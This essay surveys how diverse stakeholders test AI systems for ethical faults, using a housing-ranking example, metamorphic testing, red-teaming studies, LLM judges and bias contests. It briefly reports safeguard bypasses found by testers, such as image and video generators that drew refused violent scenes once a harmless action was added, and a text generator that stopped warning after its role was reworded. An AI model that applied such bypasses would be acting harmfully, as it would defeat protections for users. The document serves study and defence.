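# Involving Diverse Stakeholders in Testing the Ethical Behaviour of AI Systems

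## What ethical testing of an AI system involves

Ethical testing means running or examining an AI system on chosen cases to find behaviour that is unfair, harmful or otherwise wrong. The system may score or rank people, like a program that sorts loan applications, or generate text or images, like a chatbot. People have to choose the cases and decide whether the system behaved acceptably in them. A tester is anyone who takes part in this work, with or without technical training.

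Software engineers have a formal version of ethical testing, called ethical acceptance testing. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe a development team turning abstract principles, such as fairness or privacy, into requirements for a particular system and testing the system against them. Each requirement needs an acceptance criterion that a person or a machine can check later, and the team should revise or remove any requirement that can't be checked. The tests then act as a contract between the development team and the customer, which for many systems leaves out the people with the most to lose.

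### A housing tool as an example

Suppose a city has 20 public flats to offer this month and 400 applicants, and buys a tool to rank them. This tool, the system under test, is invented but modelled on a real algorithm that a US county had used for over two years to prioritise homeless people for scarce housing. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people about that algorithm in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*. The algorithm uses a person's administrative records to estimate how likely three things are over the next 12 months if the person stays homeless: more than four emergency room visits, a publicly funded psychiatric admission, and a jail booking. It turns these estimates into a score from 1 to 10.

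To test the city's tool, people first need a test model, a simplified account of what the system takes in, does and should do. In this model, the tool takes in county records of hospital visits, psychiatric admissions and jail bookings. It gives each applicant a score from 1 to 10 and sorts the applicants by score, and a housing officer offers flats from the top of the list. The tool should rank first the people who would suffer most from another year without a home.

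A test case is one situation put to the system, with its input and the expected behaviour. The list of fields below is slightly shortened from Lu and colleagues' list.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | H-07 |
| Situation | Two people apply in the same week. Applicant A has lived in a shelter for three years. Applicant B left a violent partner three weeks ago and sleeps in a car with a small child. |
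| Precondition | Both are eligible for a two-room flat |
| Steps | Enter both applications, run the ranking, note scores and positions |
| Input | A: six emergency room visits and one jail booking in the past year. B: no county records. |
| Expected result | B ranks at least as high as A |
| Actual result | A scores 8 and ranks 11th. B scores 2 and ranks 260th. |
| Status | Fail |
| Written by, run by | A worker at a women's refuge, a city analyst |

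A gets a flat and B does not. The case is plausible. Frontline workers told Kuo and colleagues that people new to homelessness may have no records on file, and that people who suffer domestic violence may give false details because they fear their abuser will find them.

### The oracle problem

Nobody could have worked out the expected result from the tool's code. The code gives a low score to an applicant without records. B has no records, so an engineer who took the code as the standard would expect a 2 and mark the test as passed. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) uses the software engineering distinction between verification, which checks that a system meets its requirements, and validation, which checks that the requirements are what people actually want. The housing tool may pass verification and, if the refuge worker is right about B, fail validation.

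A test oracle is the rule, program or person that decides whether the behaviour in a test case was acceptable. The difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem, and it is much older than current AI. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, dates the term "test oracle" to 1978. Some faults need hardly any oracle. For example, a crash is nearly always an error, whatever the program is for. Where engineers have written a full specification, software can compare the output with it. When neither approach works, the remaining oracle is a person who knows the informal norms and expectations.

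Barr and colleagues also define a good oracle by comparing it with a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right by that standard, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. They concede that people can know the ground truth only in the most trivial cases. For a program that squares numbers, though, everyone at least agrees on the right answer.

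Two people who know every fact about applicants A and B can still disagree over who should come first. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026) gives a stylised case with three applicants who have all proved their claims. One has a disability, one is a veteran with a family, and one is homeless. A rule that reserves flats for particular needs houses the disabled applicant and the homeless one. A points score, which treats the different grounds for priority as interchangeable, produces a different allocation. Better evidence would not resolve this difference, because nobody disputes the evidence, so somebody has to decide what the flats are for.

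Testers can partly get around this problem by changing something that should make no difference, such as A's surname, and checking that the score stays the same. Engineers call this metamorphic testing, and it doesn't require anyone to know the correct score. But the tool could pass thousands of such checks and still put B in 260th place, so the method is not a sound oracle. Someone also has to decide what should make no difference, and the people Kuo and colleagues interviewed disagreed about that. One service provider asked how a system could be equitable if it ignored race, while several unhoused participants, including one who identified as African American, wanted race left out. In *Ethics Testing*, Tan, Wang and Li (2026), who want software to generate such tests automatically, count the missing oracle among their main obstacles.

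Systems that generate text complicate testing further. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that the same query can produce different but equally acceptable responses, and that what is acceptable may depend on the user's role. If the city adds a chatbot that explains the ranking, a terse list of risk factors may suit the housing officer but be cruel to send to B.

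One option is to make a person's judgement the standard. Barr and colleagues note that one could hold, philosophically, that human oracles are simply correct, which makes correctness a subjective human assessment. This works only if there is a single human judge. The ethical Turing test, an older proposal that Charisi and colleagues discuss, has the same problem. A system passes if its choices in a set of dilemmas are close enough to an ethicist's, so the result may depend on which ethicist is chosen. When people disagree, choosing the testers is part of defining what counts as a failure. In interviews by Kuo and colleagues, one county worker responded to the claim that a tool performs better by asking, "Whose version of better is that?"

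### Three jobs for a tester

A tester can propose harms to test for and write cases, probe the system, or judge its outputs. The refuge worker who wrote case H-07 did the first. Feeding the tool made-up applications to see what raises a score is probing, and looking at B's rank and calling it unacceptable is judging. One person may do all three, but many exercises assign them to different people.

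The jobs can also shift from people to software without anyone planning it. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, divide an audit into steps: exploring prompts, inspecting responses, reflecting on possible harm, reporting, and combining and reviewing the reports. They had 71 people test a shopping chatbot with and without AI assistants. With assistance, the average rate of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. The testers kept the final say over what counted as a failure, but they often accepted the assistant's assessment with little modification, so in practice the software did a fair share of the judging.

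The usual methods differ mainly in which job they give to whom.

| Method | Proposes harms and cases | Probes the system | Judges the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating study | Organisers | Organisers | Raters |
| Red teaming | Organisers name the target, testers often devise the attacks | Testers | Testers, separate judges or software |
| Participatory audit | Participants, within a frame the organisers set | Participants | Participants, by their own standards |

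In a rating study, the testers are raters who judge existing outputs, usually on a fixed scale. A rater for the housing tool might see 50 pairs of applicants with their ranks and mark each ranking as fair or unfair. If nobody included a pair like A and B, the rater has no way to raise it.

Red teaming tests a system by trying to make it behave badly. Red teamers include hired professionals, contractors, paid crowd workers and unpaid volunteers, according to *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025). In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them with human testers. In some, the tester only writes prompts, while others have separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting. Time limits run from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some instructions say little more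 than "make the AI behave badly", while others name a single risk and break it into subcategories. Whoever writes the instructions has therefore decided part of what to test for before the testers begin. Feffer and colleagues also ran 22,500 simulated attacks and found that instructions with explicit definitions of harm were associated with lower success rates. The attackers were language models, so this is at best a hint about how people would respond.

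Some practitioners think red teaming should involve more than looking for failures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that teams drawn from across an organisation's functions should also examine development processes and incentives. For the housing tool, such a team would ask why the city chose hospital and jail records.

In a participatory audit, users or affected people act as the auditors. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) distinguishes this from participatory design by its purpose, which is to hold an existing system to the participants' own standards rather than to help improve a system. An audit also draws on more than tests. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) treat test results as one type of evidence, alongside logs, monitoring outputs and documentation, and the auditor has to judge whether the evidence as a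 whole supports the conclusion.

### Who has a stake in the housing tool

Five roles will do for the example.

- The applicant is a decision subject, a person about whom the system informs a decision. Applicants never operate the tool and may not know that it exists.
- The housing officer uses the tool every day and meets the people behind the scores.
- The neighbour lives near the flats, or near the place where applicants now sleep. Neighbours have no direct dealings with the tool, but when they call the police they may help to create the jail records it runs on. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) uses its title phrase for people with this sort of indirect tie to a system.
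- The developer knows what the tool computes and chose, or accepted, the records it uses.
- The regulator decides which rules the tool must meet and can demand proof.

Such lists have not always included applicants. Charisi and colleagues (2017) named designers, users and regulators as the obvious parties who need assurance that a system behaves ethically, though they expected that finer categories might be needed. In *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) wanted ethical requirements to come from the people the data describe, advocacy groups and the concerned public as well.

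Role diversity is variety across these roles, while demographic diversity is variety in age, gender, ethnicity, disability, income and similar traits. A panel can have plenty of one and none of the other. For example, one panel might have a person from each of the five roles, all of them men over fifty, while a second has five applicants who differ in age, gender, ethnicity and disability. A county worker told Kuo and colleagues that when a person who went to the emergency room every week stops going because he has moved into a tent, his health is probably worse, although his need now looks lower in the records. The officer on the first panel may know this, but an applicant who sees only her own score is unlikely to spot it. On the second panel, a woman of twenty might explain that no institution has any record of her because she rides night buses for fear of assault in the shelters, which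 the five older men could easily miss.

Interviews with 21 people show that people in different roles bring up different faults, but cannot measure how much either kind of diversity changes the verdicts.

### Four views on who should test

One view is that trained evaluators should do the testing by applying written rules. Their verdicts should be consistent, and others can check them against the rules. In case H-07, somebody would write down in advance how to treat applicants without records, and every evaluator would follow that rule.

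Others prefer testers with first-hand knowledge of the harm or the work, since written rules can cover only what their writers thought of. Kuo and colleagues found that people without AI knowledge could give specific criticism of the county's algorithm once they had seen how it worked, though county workers described considerable doubt within the county that they could.

A third position is that the judges should be a representative sample of the population, because the flats are public and neither experts nor the people in the queue have an obvious right to set priorities for everyone. Charisi and colleagues lean towards this view, writing that society as a whole will eventually have to choose the criteria.

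A fourth view is that participation counts only if it carries power. Its supporters can cite *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), in which 32% of respondents said that their system affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. Outsiders mostly tried prototypes or tested usability, too late and too briefly to shape much. The county workers in the housing interviews similarly complained that their employer discouraged them from overriding the algorithm when they thought its scores were wrong. On this view, it hardly matters who wrote case H-07 if the city can file it and leave the ranking unchanged. This view is compatible with any of the other three, which disagree about who should give the verdict, because it concerns what happens afterwards.

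## The case for trained evaluators and fixed rules

People who favour trained evaluators and fixed rules want tests to be repeatable. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks needs to know whether the new version behaves worse than the old one, and it can find out only by running the same cases against the same standard both times. They also want the standard in writing, so that outsiders can check a verdict. A written list of harms helps with coverage, since testers without one may spend a week provoking insults and never check whether the chatbot will assist with scams.

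Fixed rules also help when there are too many chats for one person to read, because many evaluators or a program can share the work and still apply one standard. One researcher told Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues that a single red-teaming competition had produced more than two million chats (*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 2026). At a minute per chat, one person working full time would need almost seventeen years to read them.

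### Untrained testers and experts

Untrained raters can be careless. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a large project that collected people's preferences, removed more than 350 raters who had failed several quality or performance checks. Raters may also tire. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), the 170 people who labelled Icelandic blog comments completed fewer of the later tasks in the sequence, though this may be because they cared more about the early ones.

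Some verdicts need knowledge that most people lack. One researcher in the red-teaming interviews pointed out that it takes a chemist to judge whether a chatbot's recipe for poison gas would work. Practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) saw experts as the gold standard, but seven said cost or time kept them from using experts regularly. Policy raters, who learn to apply an organisation's written safety rules, are one substitute, though they may miss harms that the rules don't cover.

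Experts also performed best in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compared them with students, crowdworkers and a language model at labelling opinions in text. But the study used only one expert labeller, so it cannot show whether two experts would have agreed.

Two studies of chatbots and mental health tested that, with opposite results. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) supports this view. The researchers simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and language models playing users, some of them suicidal. Six clinicians trained on a 30-item form, and three of them independently rated each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model using the same form scored 0.81 for agreement with the clinicians' consensus. All six clinicians worked for Spring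 Health, the company behind the test, and received feedback between batches.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, also gave shared instructions to three psychiatrists, who rated 360 chatbot responses on eight factors. Agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a comparable scale, where 0.40 is the usual minimum. It was lowest for suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could do the most damage. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings through coherent but incompatible approaches. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third put the person's culture first.

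The studies used different material and different statistics, but the forms probably explain much of the gap. One item on Bentley and colleagues' form is whether the chatbot put at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when needed. A psychiatrist who thinks blunt questions drive people away can still tick that box. Jafari and colleagues' five-point scales let such opinions affect the score. Written rules can therefore lead experts to consistent verdicts, but partly because whoever wrote the form has already settled the dispute. Bentley and colleagues' form draws on clinical guidelines and on comments from clinicians, AI developers and people who had been suicidal.

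### Replacing the verdict with a relation

Some engineers want to go further and remove the human verdict from each test. Their main method is metamorphic testing, which the surname check on the housing tool used. Engineers call the rule that links a test's two outputs a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes cosines, whose outputs should satisfy cos(*x*) = cos(2π − *x*).

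Tan and colleagues apply the idea to harmful content in a draft framework they call ethics testing. It has five steps.

1. Choose an ethical principle. They take 17 from a review of AI guidelines, among them privacy, fairness and "do no harm".
2. Turn the principle into coverage criteria, a checklist of what the tests must reach. For "do no harm", the checklist is an existing classification of harmful content with 13 types, from publishing someone's private details to scams.
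3. Collect keywords for each type. These come from the classification, an earlier study of unethical behaviour in open-source software, and interviews with ethics researchers.
4. Take an acceptable request and alter it by a set rule that brings in a keyword. One rule renames part of a computer program, another joins a second action to a sentence, and a third rewords the role that the system should play.
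5. Check the relation. If *p* is the acceptable request and *p*′ the altered one, the system must respond to *p*′ with a warning.

No person has to read the output, and the checklist shows which types of harm the tests have left out. Tan and colleagues tried the approach in five small case studies on commercial tools. A code generator warned about violent language in a program's text but accepted it as the name of a component. An image generator refused to draw a violent scene, then drew one when the request also mentioned a harmless action, and a video generator did the same. A text generator stopped warning when the tester reworded its role. The fifth study found that the image and video functions of one tool treated similar requests differently.

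Each study used only a few requests, so the studies show that such gaps exist but provide little evidence of how common they are. One video request got through in the third study but triggered a warning in the fifth, which is a problem for a method valued for its repeatability.

The relation can also pass a bad output. In the code study, the generator once printed a warning and then delivered the violent text anyway, which counts as correct behaviour because the relation requires only a warning. The relation could fail a good output too. Suppose applicant B tells the city's chatbot that her partner threatened to kill her. Threats of violence are on the list of harms, but a policy warning would be a terrible reply. Tan and colleagues do require that an alteration preserve the unethical behaviour behind the keyword, which her message would not do, but someone has to make that judgement.

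False alarms are common. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes 561,267 test runs on three language models. When people checked 937 of the reported violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. Most of the rest came from the method's limits when applied to language.

For the housing tool, a relation could require that an applicant's score not fall when their county records are deleted and nothing else changes. This would catch the fault in case H-07, and the city could run the check on all 400 applicants in seconds. But an engineer might object that a person with no hospital visits may just be healthy. It took a refuge worker to see why the records matter, and the relation automates a check that depends on her insight.

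### Moral rules for driving systems

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, use relations for a harder judgement, which is whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid a collision. They concede that no universal moral principles exist, so they look for rules that nearly everyone accepts. Their two main sources are the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected the choices of millions of people in 233 countries and territories, and guidelines from a German government ethics commission. They arrive at four relations.

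| Relation | What must hold | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Two scenes that differ only in traits such as a person's age, gender or skin tone lead to the same driving | German guidelines, a psychological theory of moral values |
| Humans before animals | If a human and a pet are both in the scene, the car is less likely to hit the human | Moral Machine, German guidelines |
| Fewer casualties | If one lane holds fewer people than the other, casualties do not exceed the number in that lane | Moral Machine |
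| Lawful pedestrians first | The car is more likely to hit someone crossing illegally than someone crossing legally | A survey about one dilemma |

In this method, testers take a simulated scene, change one feature, such as a pedestrian's age, then run both versions and check whether the results relate as expected. Tang and colleagues used it on a commercial simulator with a built-in driving system, starting the car at speeds such as 100 km/h so that it could not stop. The car tended to hit the girl when a woman was ahead and a girl was in the next lane, and in a scene with a pedestrian and a boar on the crossing, it hit the pedestrian.

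These crashes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the second relation compares two probabilities and one crash cannot establish a probability. A crash also doesn't show whether the software chose between a human and a boar or failed to distinguish them. Tang and colleagues leave the search for causes to later work.

Tang and colleagues chose the four relations themselves, and people agree with some more than others. Putting humans before animals is about as close to consensus as moral rules come, since respondents in nearly every country preferred it. The equal treatment relation forbids favoring the young over the old, but the Moral Machine's participants tended to spare the young, so on age Tang and colleagues sided with the German commission against the participants. That may well be right, but the label "widely recognized" obscures the fact that it is a moral choice.

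The fourth relation has even weaker support. In the survey, 86% would hit a girl crossing on red rather than an elderly woman crossing on green. But the car would have hit the girl by going straight and the woman by swerving, so some respondents may have objected to swerving and cared little about the lights. The relations also don't cover conflicts between them, for example when the car must hit either two people crossing illegally or one person crossing legally.

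### Automated judges and unfamiliar rules

Testers can use relations only where someone can state them. For other cases involving millions of outputs, organisations increasingly give their written rules to a language model and let it judge. The outputs are then judged by one published standard only if the model applies those rules.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 LLM judges, three of them built for safety work, on material in English, French, Japanese, Arabic and Korean. Human annotators had recorded the type and severity of harm each request touched on, so the researchers could change the rules and work out the new correct answers. One variant treated every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. A stricter one banned any mention of the listed topics, even neutral information.

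On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts under the new rules, but they changed only about 5%. They did as well with no rules as with the original ones, which suggests that they had been relying on ideas of harm from their training.

Two further tests support this explanation. Most judges easily followed an absurd rule that made any mention of a ball sport unsafe, so they could follow unfamiliar instructions. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral labels 1 and 2, the judges adapted more than twice as well. Rewording the instructions can shift ratings, but it made little difference for most judges here.

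Explaining recent slang to the judges raised their scores by about 10% on average, but explaining regional terms brought no consistent benefit. The judges date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer models may follow unusual rules better. Still, high agreement with human raters does not by itself show that a judge follows the rules. The model in Bentley and colleagues' study, for instance, may have agreed with the clinicians because their form matched what it had already learned. Results also depend on the choice of judge. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of language models gave conflicting safety labels on 10–20% of the samples.

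### Where the lists and the evaluators come from

The 22 interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues show that many researchers who build or reuse red-teaming datasets inherit their standards. Ten reused existing collections of harmful requests, usually with their categories, and rarely questioned the definitions. One researcher who did question them removed 100 copyright requests from a well-known collection because he disagreed with how it labelled them. A team compiling a list of social stigmas kept those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.

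Researchers bring in human judgement late and informally. Most interviewees trusted people more than automated judges, but only eight used human evaluation, and most reported no specific criterion for choosing the evaluators. Some asked students or colleagues. One hired anonymous crowdworkers and worried that they might rush. Another described his evaluators as well educated, with graduate degrees and good English. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. One researcher working abroad could not decide whether requests about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law in his home country.

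Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about how large companies train their policy raters. But they weaken the claim that fixed lists and careful evaluators already give published research a common standard. Defenders of fixed rules and trained evaluators can fairly reply that this is a reason to improve the rules and train evaluators properly.

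### Revising the rules after public input

Defenders also reply that fixed rules can be revised. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) presents a method that gathers public preferences on an online deliberation platform, turns them into written principles and trains a language model to follow them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes its written rules for how its models should behave as an evolving document.

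In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI tested one way of revising its Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or as impractical.

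The 80% figure measures agreement with a model's reading of the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. If this model resembles the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested, some of the agreement may reflect the model's training rather than the text of the rules.

Defenders of fixed rules who allow revision also concede that applying a rule consistently cannot show that it is right, and that people outside the organisation may know when it is wrong. Trained evaluators then still apply the standard but can no longer claim to be its source. Revision also makes the tests somewhat less repeatable, since scores from before and after a change cannot be compared directly unless someone reruns the old tests.

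The public's degree of control depends on the procedure. In OpenAI's exercise, staff made the final decisions through internal review and did not take the finished proposals back to the participants. The company had also chosen the prompts in advance, so participants could not add their own situations.

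## The case for testers who know the harm or the work at first hand

Supporters of first-hand testers argue that some harms are familiar only to people who have suffered them or who do the work in which the system is used, so a team without such people will not know to test for those harms. Better training for evaluators would not solve this, because they can't be trained to apply a rule that no one has thought of.

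In the housing example, the refuge worker who wrote case H-07 meets people like applicant B every week. B could have written the case herself, though the worker probably has a better idea of how common B's situation is.

First-hand knowledge of the work also matters when testing text generators. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites a healthcare exercise in which medical professionals identified clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. Some faults, such as the pressure on county workers not to override the housing scores, never appear in an output. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) argues that testers should look beyond prompts to the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it.

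If first-hand experience helps, testers who have it should find faults that others miss and recognise harm in outputs that others would pass. Researchers can check both predictions. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) adds that affected communities arguably give a more legitimate verdict on what offends them. Counting faults cannot settle this moral point, because a community might have the better right to judge even if outsiders reached the same verdicts.

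### From user complaints to bias bounties

The idea grew out of complaints by people nobody had asked to test anything. Apple Card holders found gender bias in the program that set their credit limits. A group of YouTubers reported that the site was cutting off income from LGBTQ+ videos. In 2021, researchers named this practice everyday algorithm auditing, in which users detect and investigate a system's faults while using it. Such audits need no plan, and *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that the users may not even share a consistent goal.

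DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied how people look for harms in the systems they use. They chose 23 participants from 65 volunteers, inviting people from marginalised groups first. Each participant searched for harmful results in Google Images while thinking aloud, then kept a 14-day diary of possible harms in any system they used. Some later discussed their findings in workshops.

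The diaries produced 160 reports, on subjects from gender and race to body type, disability and religion. Participants earned $5 a report up to a limit of $30, so they sent at least 22 reports for no extra money. Their own experience of bias strongly guided where they looked and how they interpreted the results. This supports the case for such testers, but a panel guided by experience may overlook a harm that none of its members has met. Nobody who volunteered described themselves as very conservative, for instance. DeVos and colleagues also had no group of experts doing the same task, and they deliberately left the definition of harm broad, so the 160 reports are leads rather than confirmed faults.

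In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues came closer to testing whether ordinary users find anything new. They argue that expert audits can only test the hypotheses experts think of, and they built a tool that lets people without technical training run a large audit themselves. A group used it to audit Perspective API, a widely used program that scores how toxic a comment is. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the group found the problems experts already knew about and other biases nobody had flagged.

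In October 2020, Twitter users suspected that the company's program for cropping pictures favoured white faces over Black ones. They posted test pictures, compared the crops and exchanged evidence for and against this. The company's own analysis then confirmed that the program did not treat everyone fairly. In August 2021, Twitter tried to organise the search for further harms in the program by holding what it called the first algorithmic bias bounty, a contest with prizes for finding them.

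Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the winning entry showed the program preferred slimmer, younger, feminine and lighter-skinned faces. The runner-up found that it rarely picked out people with white hair, and the third-place entry examined a bias towards English over Arabic script in memes. Some of the successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning.

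Twitter took this as confirmation that people's lived experience lets them discover what a company can't. That may well be true, but the company did not report whether the entrants belonged to the groups whose treatment they examined. The winner also used a technical method, comparing altered versions of an input, much like the surname check on the housing tool. Twitter still set the standard for judging the entries. Its staff found the scoring rules the hardest part of the contest, because the rules had to be concrete enough to compare entries and broad enough to cover harms nobody had foreseen. They eventually gave different types of harm different numbers of points.

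AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but called the cropping program relatively unimportant. Twitter had already begun to show most pictures uncropped, and contestants could not examine the programs that choose posts and advertisements.

### What matching testers to the harm changed

STAR, a red-teaming method from Google DeepMind, offers a better test because it compares in-group testers, who belong to the group that a possible harm would affect, with out-group testers, who do not.

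The method keeps part of what defenders of fixed rules want, since testers choose only the topic of each conversation. Software fills in a template with a rule the tester should try to make the chatbot break, how forcefully to try, and a kind of use to imitate, such as looking up facts. If the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes, the template also names a group, such as Asian women or Black men. The software draws these values at random, so the conversations spread fairly evenly over the rules and groups.

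In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot in this way. In-group testers made half the attacks on each group and out-group testers made the other half. Two raters judged each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were two or more points apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both sets of reasons and gave a third verdict. Weidinger and colleagues kept the arbitrator's verdict alongside the two original ratings.

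Raters normally belonged to the group under attack, and medical professionals and fact-checkers judged the rules in their own fields. To measure the effect of matching, the researchers also gave some conversations about hate speech and stereotypes to raters from outside the group.

| Measure | In-group | Out-group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | No |
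| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | No |
| Hate speech conversations that raters flagged | 50% | 41% | Yes |
| Stereotype conversations that raters flagged | 44% | 41% | No |
| Both kinds of conversation together | 45% | 39% | Yes |

Matching made no significant difference to probing. In rating, it raised the share of flagged conversations by about six percentage points, but when the researchers analysed the two rules separately, they found a significant gap only for hate speech. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the combined out-group figure is lower than both of its parts, which is impossible for an ordinary average, and the paper's running text gives it as 30%.

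The result for probing is weaker evidence against first-hand testers than it looks. The instructions told everyone which group to target and which rule to break, so in-group testers could not show whether they would have looked somewhere new. The success rate also doesn't measure how realistic an attack is. Two attacks can succeed equally often even if only one resembles anything a member of the group would meet. Realism was the researchers' reason for matching attackers to groups, since they expected people to know the insults that real abusers use against their own group.

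The raters' written reasons are more informative than the percentages. In-group raters more often objected when the chatbot alluded to a group without naming it, or repeated a supposedly flattering stereotype. Out-group raters seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to counter a user's offensive remark. They were also more likely to excuse a conversation because the chatbot had added a disclaimer. So the in-group raters were not simply stricter, and a panel drawn only from them might pass some conversations that outsiders would flag. One study cannot establish how much verdicts differ between populations in general.

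Some disagreement had nothing to do with identity. Raters differed over whether a made-up story containing a stereotype promotes that stereotype, and over whether to blame a chatbot that behaved well until the tester tricked it. Agreement among all raters was 0.50, where 1 would be perfect. The arbitrators usually weighed both sides instead of picking one, and the organisers can use their reasons to see which words in a rule need a definition.

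Assigning the groups also revealed that the chatbot was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, a fault that depended little on who did the testing. Testers would miss this pattern if they checked race and gender separately, because the chatbot was no more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about one race or one gender than another.

Weidinger and colleagues also compared the subjects of the STAR conversations with those of two earlier red-teaming exercises and of real conversations that users had flagged as bad. About 30% of the flagged conversations concerned advice and recommendations, against roughly 1% of the STAR conversations and even less in the earlier exercises. The comparison is rough because the conversations came from different systems. Still, it suggests that people trying to break a chatbot raise different subjects from people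 who just use it, whatever group the testers belong to.

All the testers lived in the United States and worked in English, and the instructions covered only race and gender. The organisers also recruited fewer non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men than they had planned, which shows that demographic matching can quickly run short of testers.

### A contest without assigned groups

Testers in a university competition had the freedom that STAR's testers lacked. *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that Pennsylvania State University held in autumn 2023. Students and staff submitted screenshots of AI answers they considered biased and explained what was wrong. They could use any public AI tool, and mostly used ChatGPT. The contest had 52 entrants and 75 valid entries. Votes and an expert panel decided the prizes, which ranged from $250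 to $1,000.

The organisers did not define bias. In later interviews, nine entrants gave their own definitions, most often a failure to represent some group or the repetition of a stereotype. One entrant had asked a language model whether to hire a data science student or a language model for a job. It chose the language model, and he counted this as bias because the model had favoured itself without good reason. His entry would not have fitted a definition of bias based on a list of protected groups.

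Guo and colleagues sorted the entries that they could reproduce into eight kinds of bias.

| Kind of bias | Example from the entries |
|---|---|
| Gender | Assuming that an engineer is a man |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | Assuming that criminals are Black or Muslim |
| Age | Assuming that teenagers are likelier to cheat |
| Disability | Assuming that a deaf person can't catch a bus |
| Language | Giving speakers of a dialect smaller homes than speakers of the standard language |
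| History | Justifying wars that Western countries started |
| Culture | Recommending Western countries as safer |
| Politics | Favouring a Democratic candidate over a Republican |

Penn State's *Competition helps expose demographic and cultural biases in generative AI tools* includes one image from the contest. It was generated from a request for computer scientists winning an award at a conference, and it shows almost only younger white men.

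The contest's best result is its breadth, with entrants covering dialect, disability and national history without being told to. They also typed plain requests, as Penn State emphasised in a later account, so their findings resemble what an ordinary user might run into. But most of the serious faults, such as stereotypes about jobs and crime, were of kinds that researchers had reported for years. The contest shows that untrained people can find important biases, but it is much weaker evidence that they find ones experts overlook. Guo and colleagues compared the entrants' approaches with those in the expert literature, but no team of experts took part under the same conditions.

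The researchers' reproducibility figure also needs careful reading. They adapted 66 of the entries, ran them repeatedly on nine language models and reproduced 53, or 80%. An entry that asked a model to write something counted as reproduced if any of the nine gave even one biased answer. An entry that made a model choose between two options counted if any model chose the same option, whichever it was, in more than 70% of its answers. Such an entry would therefore have counted as reproduced even if a model reliably showed the opposite of the bias the entrant had reported.

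"Non-expert" is also a loose label. All the participants belonged to one university, and at least five of the nine interviewees studied or worked in computing. Others had expertise in other subjects. One, who held a master's degree in religious studies, noticed that a question about terrorist attacks brought up Islamist attacks but no white nationalist ones. This fits the case for testers who know a subject, but it offers little evidence about people with neither a degree nor a technical background, such as many of the applicants in the housing queue.

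### Testing for a stereotype about oneself

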